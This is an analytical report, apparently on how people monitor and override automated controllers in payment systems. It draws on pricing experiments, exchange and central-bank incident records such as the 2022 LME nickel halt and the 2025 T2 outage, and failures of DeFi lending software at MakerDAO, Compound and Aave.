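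Two pricing studies found a similar division. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, researchers modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from their past prices, then showed them what the model would charge. Profits on those quotes rose by 11%. The models had no extra information, so the gain came from applying the salespeople's own policies more consistently. Salespeople still made more profit than the models on unusual or complicated quotes. A bank could similarly show cash managers what they normally do in a given situation, which would be easier to supervise than a policy they had never used.

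At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms price most products, while managers watch them and can step in. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two experiments there on more than 700,000 products. They found that managers' interventions can reduce profit. The first experiment concentrated on products where interventions were forecast to do badly, so its result does not describe the average intervention. But it suggests that a company can predict some bad overrides before they take effect. A payment operator could use such a forecast to decide when to ask the duty officer to reconsider an override, but blocking the override would be risky in conditions missing from the data behind the forecast.

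### Too few interventions and too many

People in the monitoring studies intervened too little, while the companies' staff often intervened too much. Planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts, and the car-parts buyers rejected most of the software's recommendations. The most likely explanation is that a planner who has to review a forecast feels responsible for improving it, while a person who watches software act by itself has to notice a problem before doing anything. None of these studies compares the two arrangements directly.

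If the explanation is right, putting a human in the loop would replace missed failures with needless changes. It can also slow people down without improving the decision. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. For a setting that changes every few minutes, a payment operator would probably do better to let the controller act within narrow bounds and reserve human decisions for a few clear alarms.

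Feedback might reduce needless changes, but not always. Fildes and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts although their screens showed that this was making the forecasts less accurate and losing them money. At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments made just after one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, about the same share as among all adjustments. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report better results from shops where managers could depart from a program's price recommendations. Two changes to how the program worked with the managers increased both their use of it and the shops' revenue.

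Forecasters see how their forecasts turned out every week or month, but a payment officer may override a controller only once a year and never learn what would have happened otherwise. The operator could simulate each episode with and without the override and show the officer both results. Those results would depend on the simulator's assumptions about how banks behave.

While software is still learning, overrides can affect its data as well as its rewards. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a theoretical paper, explains that a manager who changes a price also changes the sales data behind the algorithm's next recommendation. A needless override can therefore still do harm after the officer has reversed it.

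Average profit is a poor measure of an override whose main purpose is to prevent a disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe unsupervised pricing programs that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny each, at a cost of up to £100,000 to many small sellers. A preset price limit would have caught these errors more cheaply than a person, but no preset limit covers every mistake. Suppose that a payment operator's staff make 100 needless interventions a year at a cost of £10,000 each, and prevent a £20 million loss once in ten years. The operator gains £1 million a year on average from their work, but a 12-month trial would have about a 90% chance of including no such event, in which case it would show a loss of £1 million.

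## Incident records from payment systems and exchanges

Short trials usually miss rare disasters, so evidence of how staff handle them has to come from the disasters themselves. Regulators and operators have published detailed accounts of several. Two happened in trading. The London Metal Exchange (LME) had to halt its nickel market in 2022, and the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012. The others are outages at payment systems run by central banks. None is known to have involved a learned controller, but in each case people had to notice a fault in an automatic system, find the cause and agree on what to do.

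### How the LME's price bands worked

The LME's main nickel contract is an agreement to deliver the metal in three months, and about 95% of trading in it takes place on an electronic platform. From January 2018, European rules required such platforms to have automatic controls on sudden price movements. The LME used two. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, describes them in detail.

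The dynamic price band rejected any order too far from a reference price, which moved a little with each new order. It was meant mainly to catch typing errors and faulty trading programs. The static band was five times as wide and limited how far the price could move within about an hour. Staff could switch each band between three standard widths, enter a different width, move the reference price or suspend the bands, but they could not suspend the dynamic band alone.

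The dynamic band adjusted itself by a written formula, but its width was a fixed number of dollars, so it allowed a smaller percentage movement as the price rose. As a result, the band rejected more genuine orders as the market moved further. The widest standard setting for nickel was $470, which was 1.6% of the price at the start of 7 March 2022 but only 0.8% in the early hours of 8 March.

Staff therefore came to see the bands as an obstacle. Since March 2021, they had sometimes suspended the bands during sharp movements in tin and copper because they could not update the widths by hand fast enough. An internal report in October 2021 warned that this left the market unprotected against errors. No written policy mentioned the practice, and nobody had asked senior managers to approve it. When outside reviewers doubted that the LME could restrain a volatile market, the exchange pointed to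 the static band and did not mention that staff sometimes switched it off.

### The day before

The price of nickel rose quickly after Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine. Some traders held short positions: they had sold nickel they did not yet own and would lose money if the price went up. The LME's clearing house requires traders' brokers to cover such losses with cash payments called margin. Traders who bought nickel to limit their losses pushed the price higher.

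On Monday 7 March the static band blocked trades for the first time in any metal. In the early hours, London time, staff in Hong Kong widened it in four steps from $2,350 to $6,000. They asked colleagues in London whether the exchange should pause trading, as the Shanghai exchange had done, and the colleagues replied that the LME did not do that. The Hong Kong staff were hesitant to suspend the bands because they could not tell whether some of the very high prices were mistakes, but when they asked whether doing so would be reasonable, the London staff said it would be.

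The price ended the day at $50,300 a tonne, up more than 65%. A committee met at 16:00 and considered a price limit, but most members expected the price to fall. Senior managers kept the option of halting trading and told the FCA that they would review the position between 08:00 and 09:00 the next morning. Nobody told the Hong Kong staff about these concerns or asked them to call if the price kept rising. The only warning they received, in a handover email, was that they might need to suspend the bands again.

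### The morning of 8 March 2022

Between 01:00 and 07:30 London time, a team in Hong Kong watched the market, usually two people and sometimes one.

| London time | Price ($ a tonne) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:22 | 50,225 | Hong Kong staff email a price alert to four mailboxes that nobody monitors at night |
| 02:54 | 53,980 | They send a second alert |
| 03:38 | | They widen the dynamic band to $540 and email London managers to suggest a new, wider setting, so that they can avoid suspending the bands |
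| 04:42 | 59,970 | They send another alert |
| 04:49 | 60,000 | They suspend both bands |
| 05:04 | | They report the suspension by email to senior managers of their own team |
| About 05:30 | | An LME board member wakes up and sees the price on a mobile phone |
| 05:44 | 70,000 | |
| 06:07 | | The board member proposes a halt in a message to other senior managers |
| 06:08 | 101,365 | The price peaks |
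| 06:33 | 80,010 | |
| 07:30 | About 80,000 | Managers meet and decide to halt trading |
| 08:15 | | Trading stops |

The Hong Kong staff believed that suspending the bands was part of their job, and they never called the managers who were available overnight, although they had their telephone numbers. Their training covered errors and technical faults, and they believed a genuine price rise should be left to the market. Traders were also telephoning and emailing to complain about rejected orders.

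In the 79 minutes after the suspension, the price rose by $41,365. The static band had allowed $6,000 an hour, or about $7,900 over the same period. The LME accepted that the price rose faster than it would have with working controls, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. Even so, the bands might not have prevented the crisis, since staff might have gone on widening them. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) points out that the FCA did not need to decide whether the bands would have been adequate.

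When nickel trading resumed on 16 March, the LME limited daily price movements to 15%. A firm limit of that size would have capped the price at about $55,290 on 8 March. Nickel passed that level between 02:54 and 04:42, before anybody suspended the price bands, so the limit would have worked without a decision from staff or managers.

The LME also commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which reported in January 2023 on why the price rose. The review covers little about supervision because its scope excluded decision-making at the exchange and its clearing house (Euronews, 2022). It found that four holders of large short positions and one financial firm on the other side were at the centre of events (Home, 2023). Much of this trading took place privately, outside the exchange. The LME (2023) emphasised this in its response, and the FCA agrees that private trades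 were the largest cause of the volatility. The exchange could not see those positions at the time. A payment operator is better placed because every payment and balance is in its own system, though it can't see why a bank is holding payments back.

### How managers stopped the market

The halt came two hours and eight minutes after the board member's proposal. The managers were working towards 09:00, when the next margin payments fell due. At that morning's prices, those payments came to $19.7 billion, and several brokers would probably have defaulted. The halt came 45 minutes before the deadline but more than two hours after the peak. Whether it was in time depends on which harm an operator wants to prevent, and a payment operator would have to decide that before estimating $T_{\text{harm}}$.

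A board member authorised the halt at 08:12, and trading stopped three minutes later. The managers had not correctly diagnosed the problem when they acted, because they did not learn until about 9 March that the bands had been off. During two days of discussion, nobody had asked how the price could rise so fast if the bands were working. The incident supports switching to a safe mode first and investigating afterwards.

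Later that day the LME cancelled $13.4 billion of trades made since midnight, and the High Court ruled that it had the power to do so, as Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE* explains. A payment operator could not do the same, because settled payments are final.

The LME had no reliable record of its band settings, and staff reconstructed a list afterwards. The exchange did not tell the FCA about the suspension until 19 May. A learned controller might change its settings hundreds of times a day, so an operator would need an automatic log of each change and each override.

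Of these incidents, the nickel case is the closest to manual adjustment of a self-adjusting system, and the manual adjustment caused the damage. Something similar could happen with a controller that sets the gap between matching runs. If it kept calculating a gap longer than its ten-minute ceiling, staff would receive repeated alarms, which they could silence by raising the ceiling. One safeguard would be to let duty staff tighten the bounds or return to the fixed gap on their own authority, but require a senior manager's approval to loosen the bounds.

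### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's software could do serious damage in minutes because the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

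The router contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, but they did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated the old function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

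The first sign came at 08:01 on 1 August, when an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and the disabled old function. It sent 97 before the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Their importance is much clearer in hindsight than it would have been in a full inbox, but a proper alarm in the 89 minutes before the market opened could have prevented the loss.

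After 09:30, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Senior staff saw almost at once that a very large position was building up in one account. That account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen issued no alarms, did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

Technical staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then began to run the old function too, so more customer orders set off the fault. By the time Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

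Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any automatic block. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed it in less than a second. That was too fast for anyone to react, but staff could have disconnected the router in the first few minutes. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

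The failed repair shows the risk of relying on a fallback mode. Staff went back to an earlier version, apparently assuming it was safe, but it contained the fault. A fixed two-minute gap is far simpler than Knight's router, but if a learned controller had been setting the gap for years, the software around it might have changed. An operator could run the fixed gap for one day each month to check that it still works.

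A bank is better protected than Knight was in one respect, because a faulty cash-management program can't spend more than the bank's balance and credit. The program could still use up the day's liquidity in minutes on payments the bank would have to ask other banks to return.

Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not ask whether its others could send wrong orders too.

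### The T2 outage of February 2025

The European Central Bank (ECB) and four national central banks run T2, the euro area's real-time gross settlement system. T2 settled about 431,000 payments in euros a day in 2025, worth €1.9 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A connected system, T2S, settles securities trades.

T2S failed shortly after 08:00 on 27 February 2025, and T2 failed about two hours later. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), which is based on interviews and the ECB's messages to banks, reports that in telephone calls that morning, crisis managers at the central banks blamed an error in the database that the two systems share. If they were right, moving to the backup site would have copied the error there, so staff stayed on the main site and searched through transactions to find it.

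The database was not at fault. A hardware component in the storage system had failed, and so had the mechanism that should have taken over from it, a combination that the supplier described as unprecedented. Staff established this only in the afternoon. They started the move to the backup site shortly before 16:00, finished it at 17:15, and resumed settlement at 18:00. (The ECB's annual report gives outages of about ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, but the times reported on the day fit the reverse.)

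The crisis managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments at 11:30. Banks had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. Thousands of people in Greece and Austria received pensions, wages or welfare payments late. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, the disruption to securities settlement continued into the next day and spread beyond the currencies that T2S handles.

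The wrong diagnosis delayed settlement by several hours because the choice of fallback depended on it. The move took about two hours, so if staff had begun it at 11:30, settlement could have resumed at around 13:30 instead of 18:00. A failed attempt would have wasted those two hours. On these figures alone, the move was worth trying if its chance of success was above 31%. But the crisis managers had good reason to hesitate, because a corrupted backup could have delayed settlement by far more than two hours and they did not know how long the search would take.

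Returning to a fixed gap between matching runs does not carry that risk. It copies no data from the failed part of the system, and if the controller did not cause the failure, the banks lose only whatever benefit the controller was providing.

### When extending the day stops helping

After the outage, the ECB kept T2 open until midnight to work through the backlog. Such an extension helps only if banks can stay open too. Debeaumont (2026), in *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, reports a survey of 107 users of T2 and T2S. More than half can keep their own systems running until at least 22:00 without great effort, but only about a third can do so until midnight.

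The ECB is working out how late it can decide to finish the day on its emergency system. If banks and central banks need $X$ hours on that system for the most critical payments, preparation has to begin by 22:00 minus $X$. If $X$ were four hours, an invented figure, the deadline would be 18:00, which is when T2 resumed in February 2025. At the deadline, staff would stop waiting for a repair, whether or not they had found the cause.

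The emergency system has also been tested more since then. Körner (2026), in *Operational matters*, describes plans for a March 2026 trial with real payments that was mandatory for the most important banks.

T2 has had smaller faults that show other ways a response can fail. On 24 November 2025, it slowed severely from 16:00. Körner traces this to an update that was meant to make a log easier to read but instead used up processing capacity. Staff stopped the process responsible at 20:05, more than four hours later, and restarted the scheduler at 20:50. Operators who want a detailed log of a learned controller should test how much capacity the log needs.

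The ECB acknowledges in *Regular reporting on operational matters* (2024) that, during an earlier fault, staff decided to delay the deadline for payments between banks, but nobody put the decision into effect. Staff who override a setting therefore need confirmation from the system that the change has taken effect.

### Fedwire and CHAPS

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, stopped on 24 February 2021 because an automated maintenance process at a data centre had started by accident during business hours. Staff noticed the problem at about 11:15 Eastern time. The same day, the Federal Reserve attributed the outage to an operational error, and this first public diagnosis seems to have been right. Service returned in mid-afternoon, between three and four hours after the failure, and Fedwire closed later than usual. The brief public notices did not separate the time spent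 on diagnosis from the time spent on recovery.

On 20 October 2014, the Bank of England's settlement system for CHAPS payments failed at the start of the day, and settlement resumed at about 15:30. Until then, staff made the most important payments by hand, and the Bank extended the day until 20:00. The Bank also considered using a separate emergency system but chose to repair the main one. Deloitte, which reviewed the outage for the Bank, found that routine maintenance had exposed defects from software changes in April 2013 and May 2014. A second site with the same software would have had the same defects.

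Several of these failures began when staff changed something. Knight installed new code, the Bank of England carried out maintenance, and the ECB updated a log. When a system with fixed rules fails, checking the most recent change is a good first step. This would be much less useful with a learned controller, which changes settings all day and may fail through distribution shift alone.

### How the response times compare

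| Incident | Time from failure to recovery or halt | What took longest | Fallback or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LME nickel, 2022 | 3 hours 26 minutes after staff suspended the bands | Agreement to halt trading | Trading halt |
| Knight, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Search for the cause while still connected | None prepared |
| T2, February 2025 | About 8 hours (10 for T2S) | Diagnosis | Emergency channel, then backup site |
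| T2, November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Finding and stopping the process responsible | None; staff repaired the live system |
| Fedwire, 2021 | Between 3 and 4 hours | Not published | Later closing time |
| CHAPS, 2014 | About 9½ hours | Diagnosis and repair | Payments by hand, later closing time |

In the nickel case, 41 minutes passed between the suspension of the bands and the board member happening to see the price. The board member proposed a halt 37 minutes later, the meeting began 83 minutes after that, and trading stopped after another 45 minutes. In the hypothetical case of the misread lull, the other banks could wait 25 minutes. None of the six responses would have met that deadline, and at the LME it would have passed before anyone senior knew of the problem.

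These times add to the doubts about allowing only 10 minutes for diagnosis. At T2 in February 2025, diagnosis took several hours, even though the system had visibly stopped and experts from the suppliers and central banks were available. But most of these operators needed to know the cause because they had to repair something. Staff who can return to a fixed gap don't need to know the cause first, so the LME's three minutes from authorisation to halt may be a better guide to how quickly they could act.

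Most of the outages were easy to detect. It is obvious when a settlement system stops, or when a metal's price doubles overnight, if senior staff are awake to see it. When a controller sets a poor but permitted gap, there is no comparable signal, so detection would probably take longer, even if the correction were simpler.

### Which incidents become public

All six cases went badly, which is why detailed accounts of them exist. Faults that staff correct quickly are usually recorded only in an internal log. Suppose an operator has 50 faults a year, and staff fix 48 of them in ten minutes each and the other two in eight hours each. The average repair time is about 29 minutes. If only the two long outages become public, the published average is eight hours, nearly 17 times as long.

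The ECB reports small faults in T2 as well as large ones, so its records give some idea of what share of incidents are serious. It counts two of T2's 43 incidents in 2025 as major. Some of the others caused short delays, including one in January that made a settlement phase start at 20:30, an hour late (Writzl, 2025, *Operational matters*). PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that a single software update caused two outages in the summer of 2026, and that staff ended the second in under an hour. The second outage suggests that the first repair restored the service without removing the cause.

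Bad interventions can also stay hidden when they happen to do no harm. LME staff suspended price bands many times before March 2022, and outsiders learned of the practice only because the nickel market collapsed. Counting the overrides that ended without trouble would have made the practice look safe.

These accounts had different purposes. The FCA and the SEC were establishing that firms had broken rules, so they concentrated on missing procedures and on warnings that were ignored, and said less about what staff did well. The ECB was describing its own system. Its annual report mentions the misdiagnosis, but it gives the February outage one short box and does not say when staff identified the hardware as the cause.

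Availability figures cannot replace such accounts. T2 was available 99.8% of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7%, although it had been down for a large part of a working day. It is open for 22.5 hours on each of about 255 days, so an eight-hour outage reduces the yearly figure by only 0.14 percentage points. The ECB notes that the measure also leaves out partial failures. The misread lull would not lower it, because the system never closed. An operator that used a learned controller would have to record long queues and unusual settings as incidents even when the system stayed open, or the controller's failures might never be recorded.

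## Blockchain lending systems that adjust their own settings

Lending systems on public blockchains already keep the kind of record that an operator of a learned controller would need. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. The lending systems are programs on the blockchain that hold deposits, make loans against collateral and change some of their own settings. The ledger records each change with a timestamp, so outsiders can often time a fault and its repair to the minute. The code determines who may intervene. The settings mostly follow written formulas, so these cases are more useful for studying authority and response times than for studying learning.

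### RAI's feedback rule

RAI is a stablecoin without a fixed dollar value. Users create it by borrowing against ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and a program maintains a target price that moves slowly. In simplified form, the target changes at a yearly rate of

$$r(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad e = \frac{\text{target} - \text{market price}}{\text{target}}$$

The first term responds to the current error and the second to the sum of past errors, so a small error that persists produces a growing response. If RAI trades above its target, the rate becomes negative and the target starts to fall. This makes RAI less attractive to hold and cheaper to owe, which should bring the market price down.

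Suppose the target is $3.00 and RAI has traded at $3.06 for five days. The error is −2%, which adds up to −10 percent-days over that period. With invented values of 1 for $K_P$ and 0.2 per day for $K_I$, the rate is −2% − 2% = −4% a year, and the target falls by about 0.03 cents over the next day.

The sum of past errors creates a problem for anyone who overrides such a rule. If the market price returned to the target, the first term would drop to zero, but the second would still push the target down by 2% a year. RAI's program lets old errors fade gradually. A payment controller built this way could keep adding up errors while staff set the gap between matching runs by hand, then make a large, unnecessary correction when they switched it back on. Staff would need to reset the sum before switching it on.

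### MakerDAO, March 2020

MakerDAO lends Dai, a stablecoin worth about a dollar, against ether and other collateral. When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, the program auctions it, and bots called keepers bid for it in Dai. In March 2020, these auctions ended once ten minutes passed without a higher bid. Holders of a token called MKR vote on settings like this time limit, and they had earlier cut it from three days, according to CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*.

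On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost over half its value in 36 hours, and heavy traffic on the blockchain delayed or blocked many bids. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) explains that about four keepers were active. One broke down for several hours, another ran out of Dai, and the other two bid almost nothing, but many of their bids won because they had no competition. According to a count cited by CoinDesk, the borrower's collateral went for free in 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations.

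That collateral was worth $8.3 million. About $5.4 million of it should have repaid loans. The program covered that loss by creating and selling new MKR, so MKR holders bore it. Borrowers lost the remaining $2.9 million or so. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gives a similar figure of up to $2.5 million.

Participants in a governance call on 12 March saw the near-zero bids as they happened, according to Scientific Governance and Risk's *Episode 77* (2020). But only a vote could change the auction rules, and the change could not take effect until 24 hours after the vote. The zero bids stopped winning because keepers found more Dai and began to compete again.

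Voters later considered longer auctions and larger lots. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the liquidation mechanism worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress.

### Compound, September and October 2021

Compound, another lending system, rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021 it adopted new reward code, Proposal 62, after a vote of 729,781 to 0. The code contained a bug that let some users claim far too much COMP. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes the founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that nobody could switch the payments off and that any change required a seven-day process. He estimated the worst case at 280,000 COMP, or about $80 million.

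Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that within hours of the discovery, a developer submitted Proposal 63 to stop the rewards temporarily. About 87% of votes supported it, but the developer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that collect COMP. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those programs and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault.

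By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000, worth roughly $57 million at the price in Leshner's estimate. Another 130,000 remained in the faulty program. The total exceeds Leshner's worst case because someone used a public function during the wait to move more COMP from a reserve into that program.

According to Blockworks, the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to reduce the founding company's control. It also gave people time to find the flaw in Proposal 63. But the same delay applied to a new reward scheme and an emergency stop. The unanimous vote had not caught the original bug, and a large vote does not necessarily mean that many people have checked the code. Hartnell and Battaglia (2024), in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, report that about 13 delegates could steer a majority at Compound in 2024.

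### Aave's interest-rate software, February 2026

Aave, also a lending system, comes closer to a controller that adjusts settings during the day. It raises its interest rate as borrowers take up more of the deposits in a pool. Let $u$ be the share of deposits on loan and $u^*$ a threshold. Above the threshold, the borrowing rate is

$$\text{rate} = s_1 + s_2\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \frac{u-u^*}{1-u^*}$$

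In the main pool for WETH, a tradable form of ether, $s_2$ was fixed at 20% until Aave's voters let software from Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm, adjust it. The published rule multiplies $s_2$ by $e^{k\phi\Delta t}$ after each interval $\Delta t$, where $k$ sets the speed. Borrowing should therefore become steadily more expensive while $u$ is above the threshold. $s_2$ can change by at most four percentage points every eight hours.

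*Retro*, by LlamaRisk, a second risk firm that Aave partly funds, describes what happened under stress. On 6 February 2026, $u$ passed the 92% threshold. Six hours later, $u$ was 95.42% and $s_2$ fell from 8% to 6.5%. The borrowing rate was then 5.13%. It would have been 5.77% without the cut, or 10.9% under the old fixed setting. On 14 and 15 February, borrowers took up 99.85% of deposits, but $s_2$ stayed at 6.73% for 43 hours after $u$ had crossed the threshold, by then 94%.

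LlamaRisk considered this a departure from the published rule, including its 8% floor. Chaos Labs replied that 8% was only a starting value and that it had cut $s_2$ deliberately, because higher rates could have made many borrowers sell at the same time. It attributed the long pauses partly to the limits on updates. The four-point limit can't explain the weak response to the second episode, since it would have allowed 10.73% immediately and 14.73% eight hours later.

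The February episodes caused no bad debts, and later events give Chaos Labs' argument some support. In April, with WETH pools fully lent out after an attack, LlamaRisk and the other firm that had to sign each manual change cut $s_2$ to 3% in the main pool and 1.5% in several others. The right value under stress evidently depends on judgement.

The public record showed each new value but not the reason for it, so it couldn't settle the argument. Chaos Labs ran the calculation on its own computers and did not publish the internal settings. In its reply, the company describes its policy both as deliberate stewardship and as the output of an algorithm, so a reader can't tell which changes a person made. A payment operator's log should therefore also record who or what made each change, and why.

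### The wrongful liquidations of March 2026

Another of Aave's automatic settings caused direct losses a few weeks later. It limits the price that Aave accepts for wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against another token, stETH, as it earns income. The limit protects lenders from somebody who inflates the price in order to borrow too much. Aave calculates the highest exchange rate it will accept as

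$$\text{cap} = R + g\,(t - t_0)$$

where $R$ is a past exchange rate, $t_0$ is the time it refers to and $g$ is the permitted growth per second.

On 10 March, new software from Chaos Labs tried to update $R$ and $t_0$ together. $R$ had not changed for over a year. The update would have raised it from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier, but a safety bound let $R$ rise by only 3% every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919. No such bound applied to $t_0$, which was set to seven days earlier as planned. The cap was therefore 1.1939, while the true exchange rate was about 1.229. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* puts the resulting price error at about 2.85%.

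| Time on 10 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 09:45 | Aave's governance process activates the software's authority |
| 11:46 | The software makes its first update, and liquidations begin |
| 11:48 | The last of 47 wrongful liquidations |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all its automatic updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:53 | Chaos Labs and another firm, BGD Labs, correct the price by hand |

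The timeline comes from LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), which estimates that borrowers lost $1.03 million. Both firms agree on how the failure happened and that it led to roughly $26 million of liquidations. Aave recovered some of the money and planned to compensate borrowers.

LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but the harm was done in two minutes and the repair took more than four hours. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* points out that a simulation, or a simple check that the new cap exceeded the current exchange rate, would have exposed the fault beforehand. Chaos Labs promised to add such a check.

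The bound helped cause the fault, because the software would have set a harmless cap if it could have raised $R$ in full. Preset bounds can therefore be dangerous when two settings have to change together. Suppose a payment controller doubles the time between matching runs and, to compensate, tries to double each bank's limit from 500 to 1,000 payments per run. If a bound holds that limit to 600, payments will wait longer and many may also miss the run. The operator should reject both changes unless it can make both in full.

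### When the automatic software stopped

Chaos Labs then gave up its role at Aave, and its automatic updates ended on 8 April. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over and made changes by hand, each requiring both signatures. This was a lot of work. *February 2026* (2026), a monthly report on Aave's risk settings, counts 213 automatic updates of just two types, or nearly eight a day.

LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* describes the manual arrangement as temporary because it takes effort and depends on a few key people. It proposes new automatic software for one group of tokens, with public inputs and internal settings. The software could lower a token's price only in small steps, because a lower price can trigger liquidations, but could raise it without that limit. A payment operator that rents its controller similarly depends on a supplier. A fixed gap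 is easier to use as a fallback than making eight manual decisions a day.

### Votes, emergency groups and automatic changes

Aave also has a small emergency group, the Protocol Guardian, which can freeze parts of the system without a vote. On 18 April 2026 an attacker exploited a link between two blockchains and obtained 116,500 rsETH tokens. According to Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the attacker used most of them as collateral to borrow about $193 million from Aave. The attack began at 17:35 UTC, and Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) dates the first freeze to 18:52, 77 minutes later. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* shows that the attacker had finished borrowing after 46 minutes, so the group acted half an hour too late even though it didn't need a vote. Its freeze did prevent further borrowing against rsETH.

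| Arrangement | Case | Time until correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, then a 24-hour delay | MakerDAO, 2020 | More than 24 hours for any change of rules | $8.3 million of collateral sold for nothing |
| Seven-day voting process | Compound, 2021 | 9 days | About $57 million not returned by mid-October |
| Small emergency group | Aave, April 2026 | 77 minutes to the first freeze | $124–230 million in possible bad debt, estimated two days later |
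| Automatic changes within bounds, with manual repair | Aave, March 2026 | 4 hours 8 minutes | $1.03 million |

The losses can't be used to rank the arrangements because the faults were so different, but the response times are more informative. A vote with a delay can't stop a fault that does its damage within a day. An emergency group cuts most of the authorisation time but still has to notice the problem. Automatic changes need no approval at the time, so a wrong change does harm as quickly as a right one helps.

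MakerDAO's repeated changes to its delay show how hard it is to choose the right length. In January 2020 there was no delay. The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020) reports that the engineers thought a bug in a new system was much more likely than an abusive vote, and that a delay would hold up the repair. By March the delay was 24 hours, and after the crash MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed cutting it to four hours. By October it was 12 hours. A team then briefly borrowed $7 million of MKR to swing a vote in its favour, and cryptonewz (2020) reports a proposal to extend the delay to 72 hours so that others could review and veto an unfair vote.

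Applying the same delay to every decision forces this choice between protection from insiders and fast repair. As with the LME's price bands, it is better to let a small group stop something immediately and to keep the delay for changes that move money, widen bounds or give software new powers. A stop can also do damage, as Proposal 63 would have done, so the group should test its stops in advance.

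### How far this applies to a central bank

A central bank has staff on duty and the legal power to act, so it can reset a gap without a week of voting. Nobody can borrow its decision-making power for a few seconds, and its staff are identifiable and answer to managers. A long delay before an override would therefore do little to protect banks. A delay before a new controller starts operating is more useful, if staff use it to run tests. Aave's software made its first, faulty update about two hours after it received authority.

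Mistaken payments are also easier to recover when the operator knows who the participants are. Compound's users were mostly anonymous, and by mid-October they had returned about 45% of the COMP they had wrongly claimed. A central bank can't undo settled payments either, but it can telephone every bank in its system and hold them to its rules.

Harm would probably spread more slowly in a payment system, because no bots earn a bonus for acting on a bad gap within seconds. In the misread lull, the other banks could wait 25 minutes. But Aave's emergency group in April and its manual repair in March both took longer than that, even though every transaction was on public record. Legal powers and known participants save time only after somebody notices a fault.

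LlamaRisk used the public ledger to reconstruct both of the software's failures from outside, but it could not inspect the software that chose the settings or block an update. Central banks have no equivalent of that ledger. An overseer could inspect the software and block updates, but only if the central bank grants these powers before the controller goes into service and its contract with any outside supplier allows them.

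## Rules and reported practice on monitoring and intervention

Few rules have been written for central banks that want to add a learned controller to their payment systems. The most detailed duties to monitor and stop automatic software apply to firms that trade securities. International guidance on AI in finance addresses banks and insurers, and standards for payment systems deal mainly with outages.

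### Two hours to recover

The main international standards for payment systems are the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* of 2012, issued by a committee of central banks, now called CPMI, and IOSCO, an association of securities regulators. Principle 17, on operational risk, requires an operator to look for plausible causes of failure, set reliability targets and keep a second site. Its continuity plan must aim to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances. The operator must test the plan regularly.

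All four central bank outages described earlier lasted longer than two hours. This does not prove a breach, because two hours is a target for the plan's design. The end-of-day target is easier to meet because the operator can postpone the end of the day.

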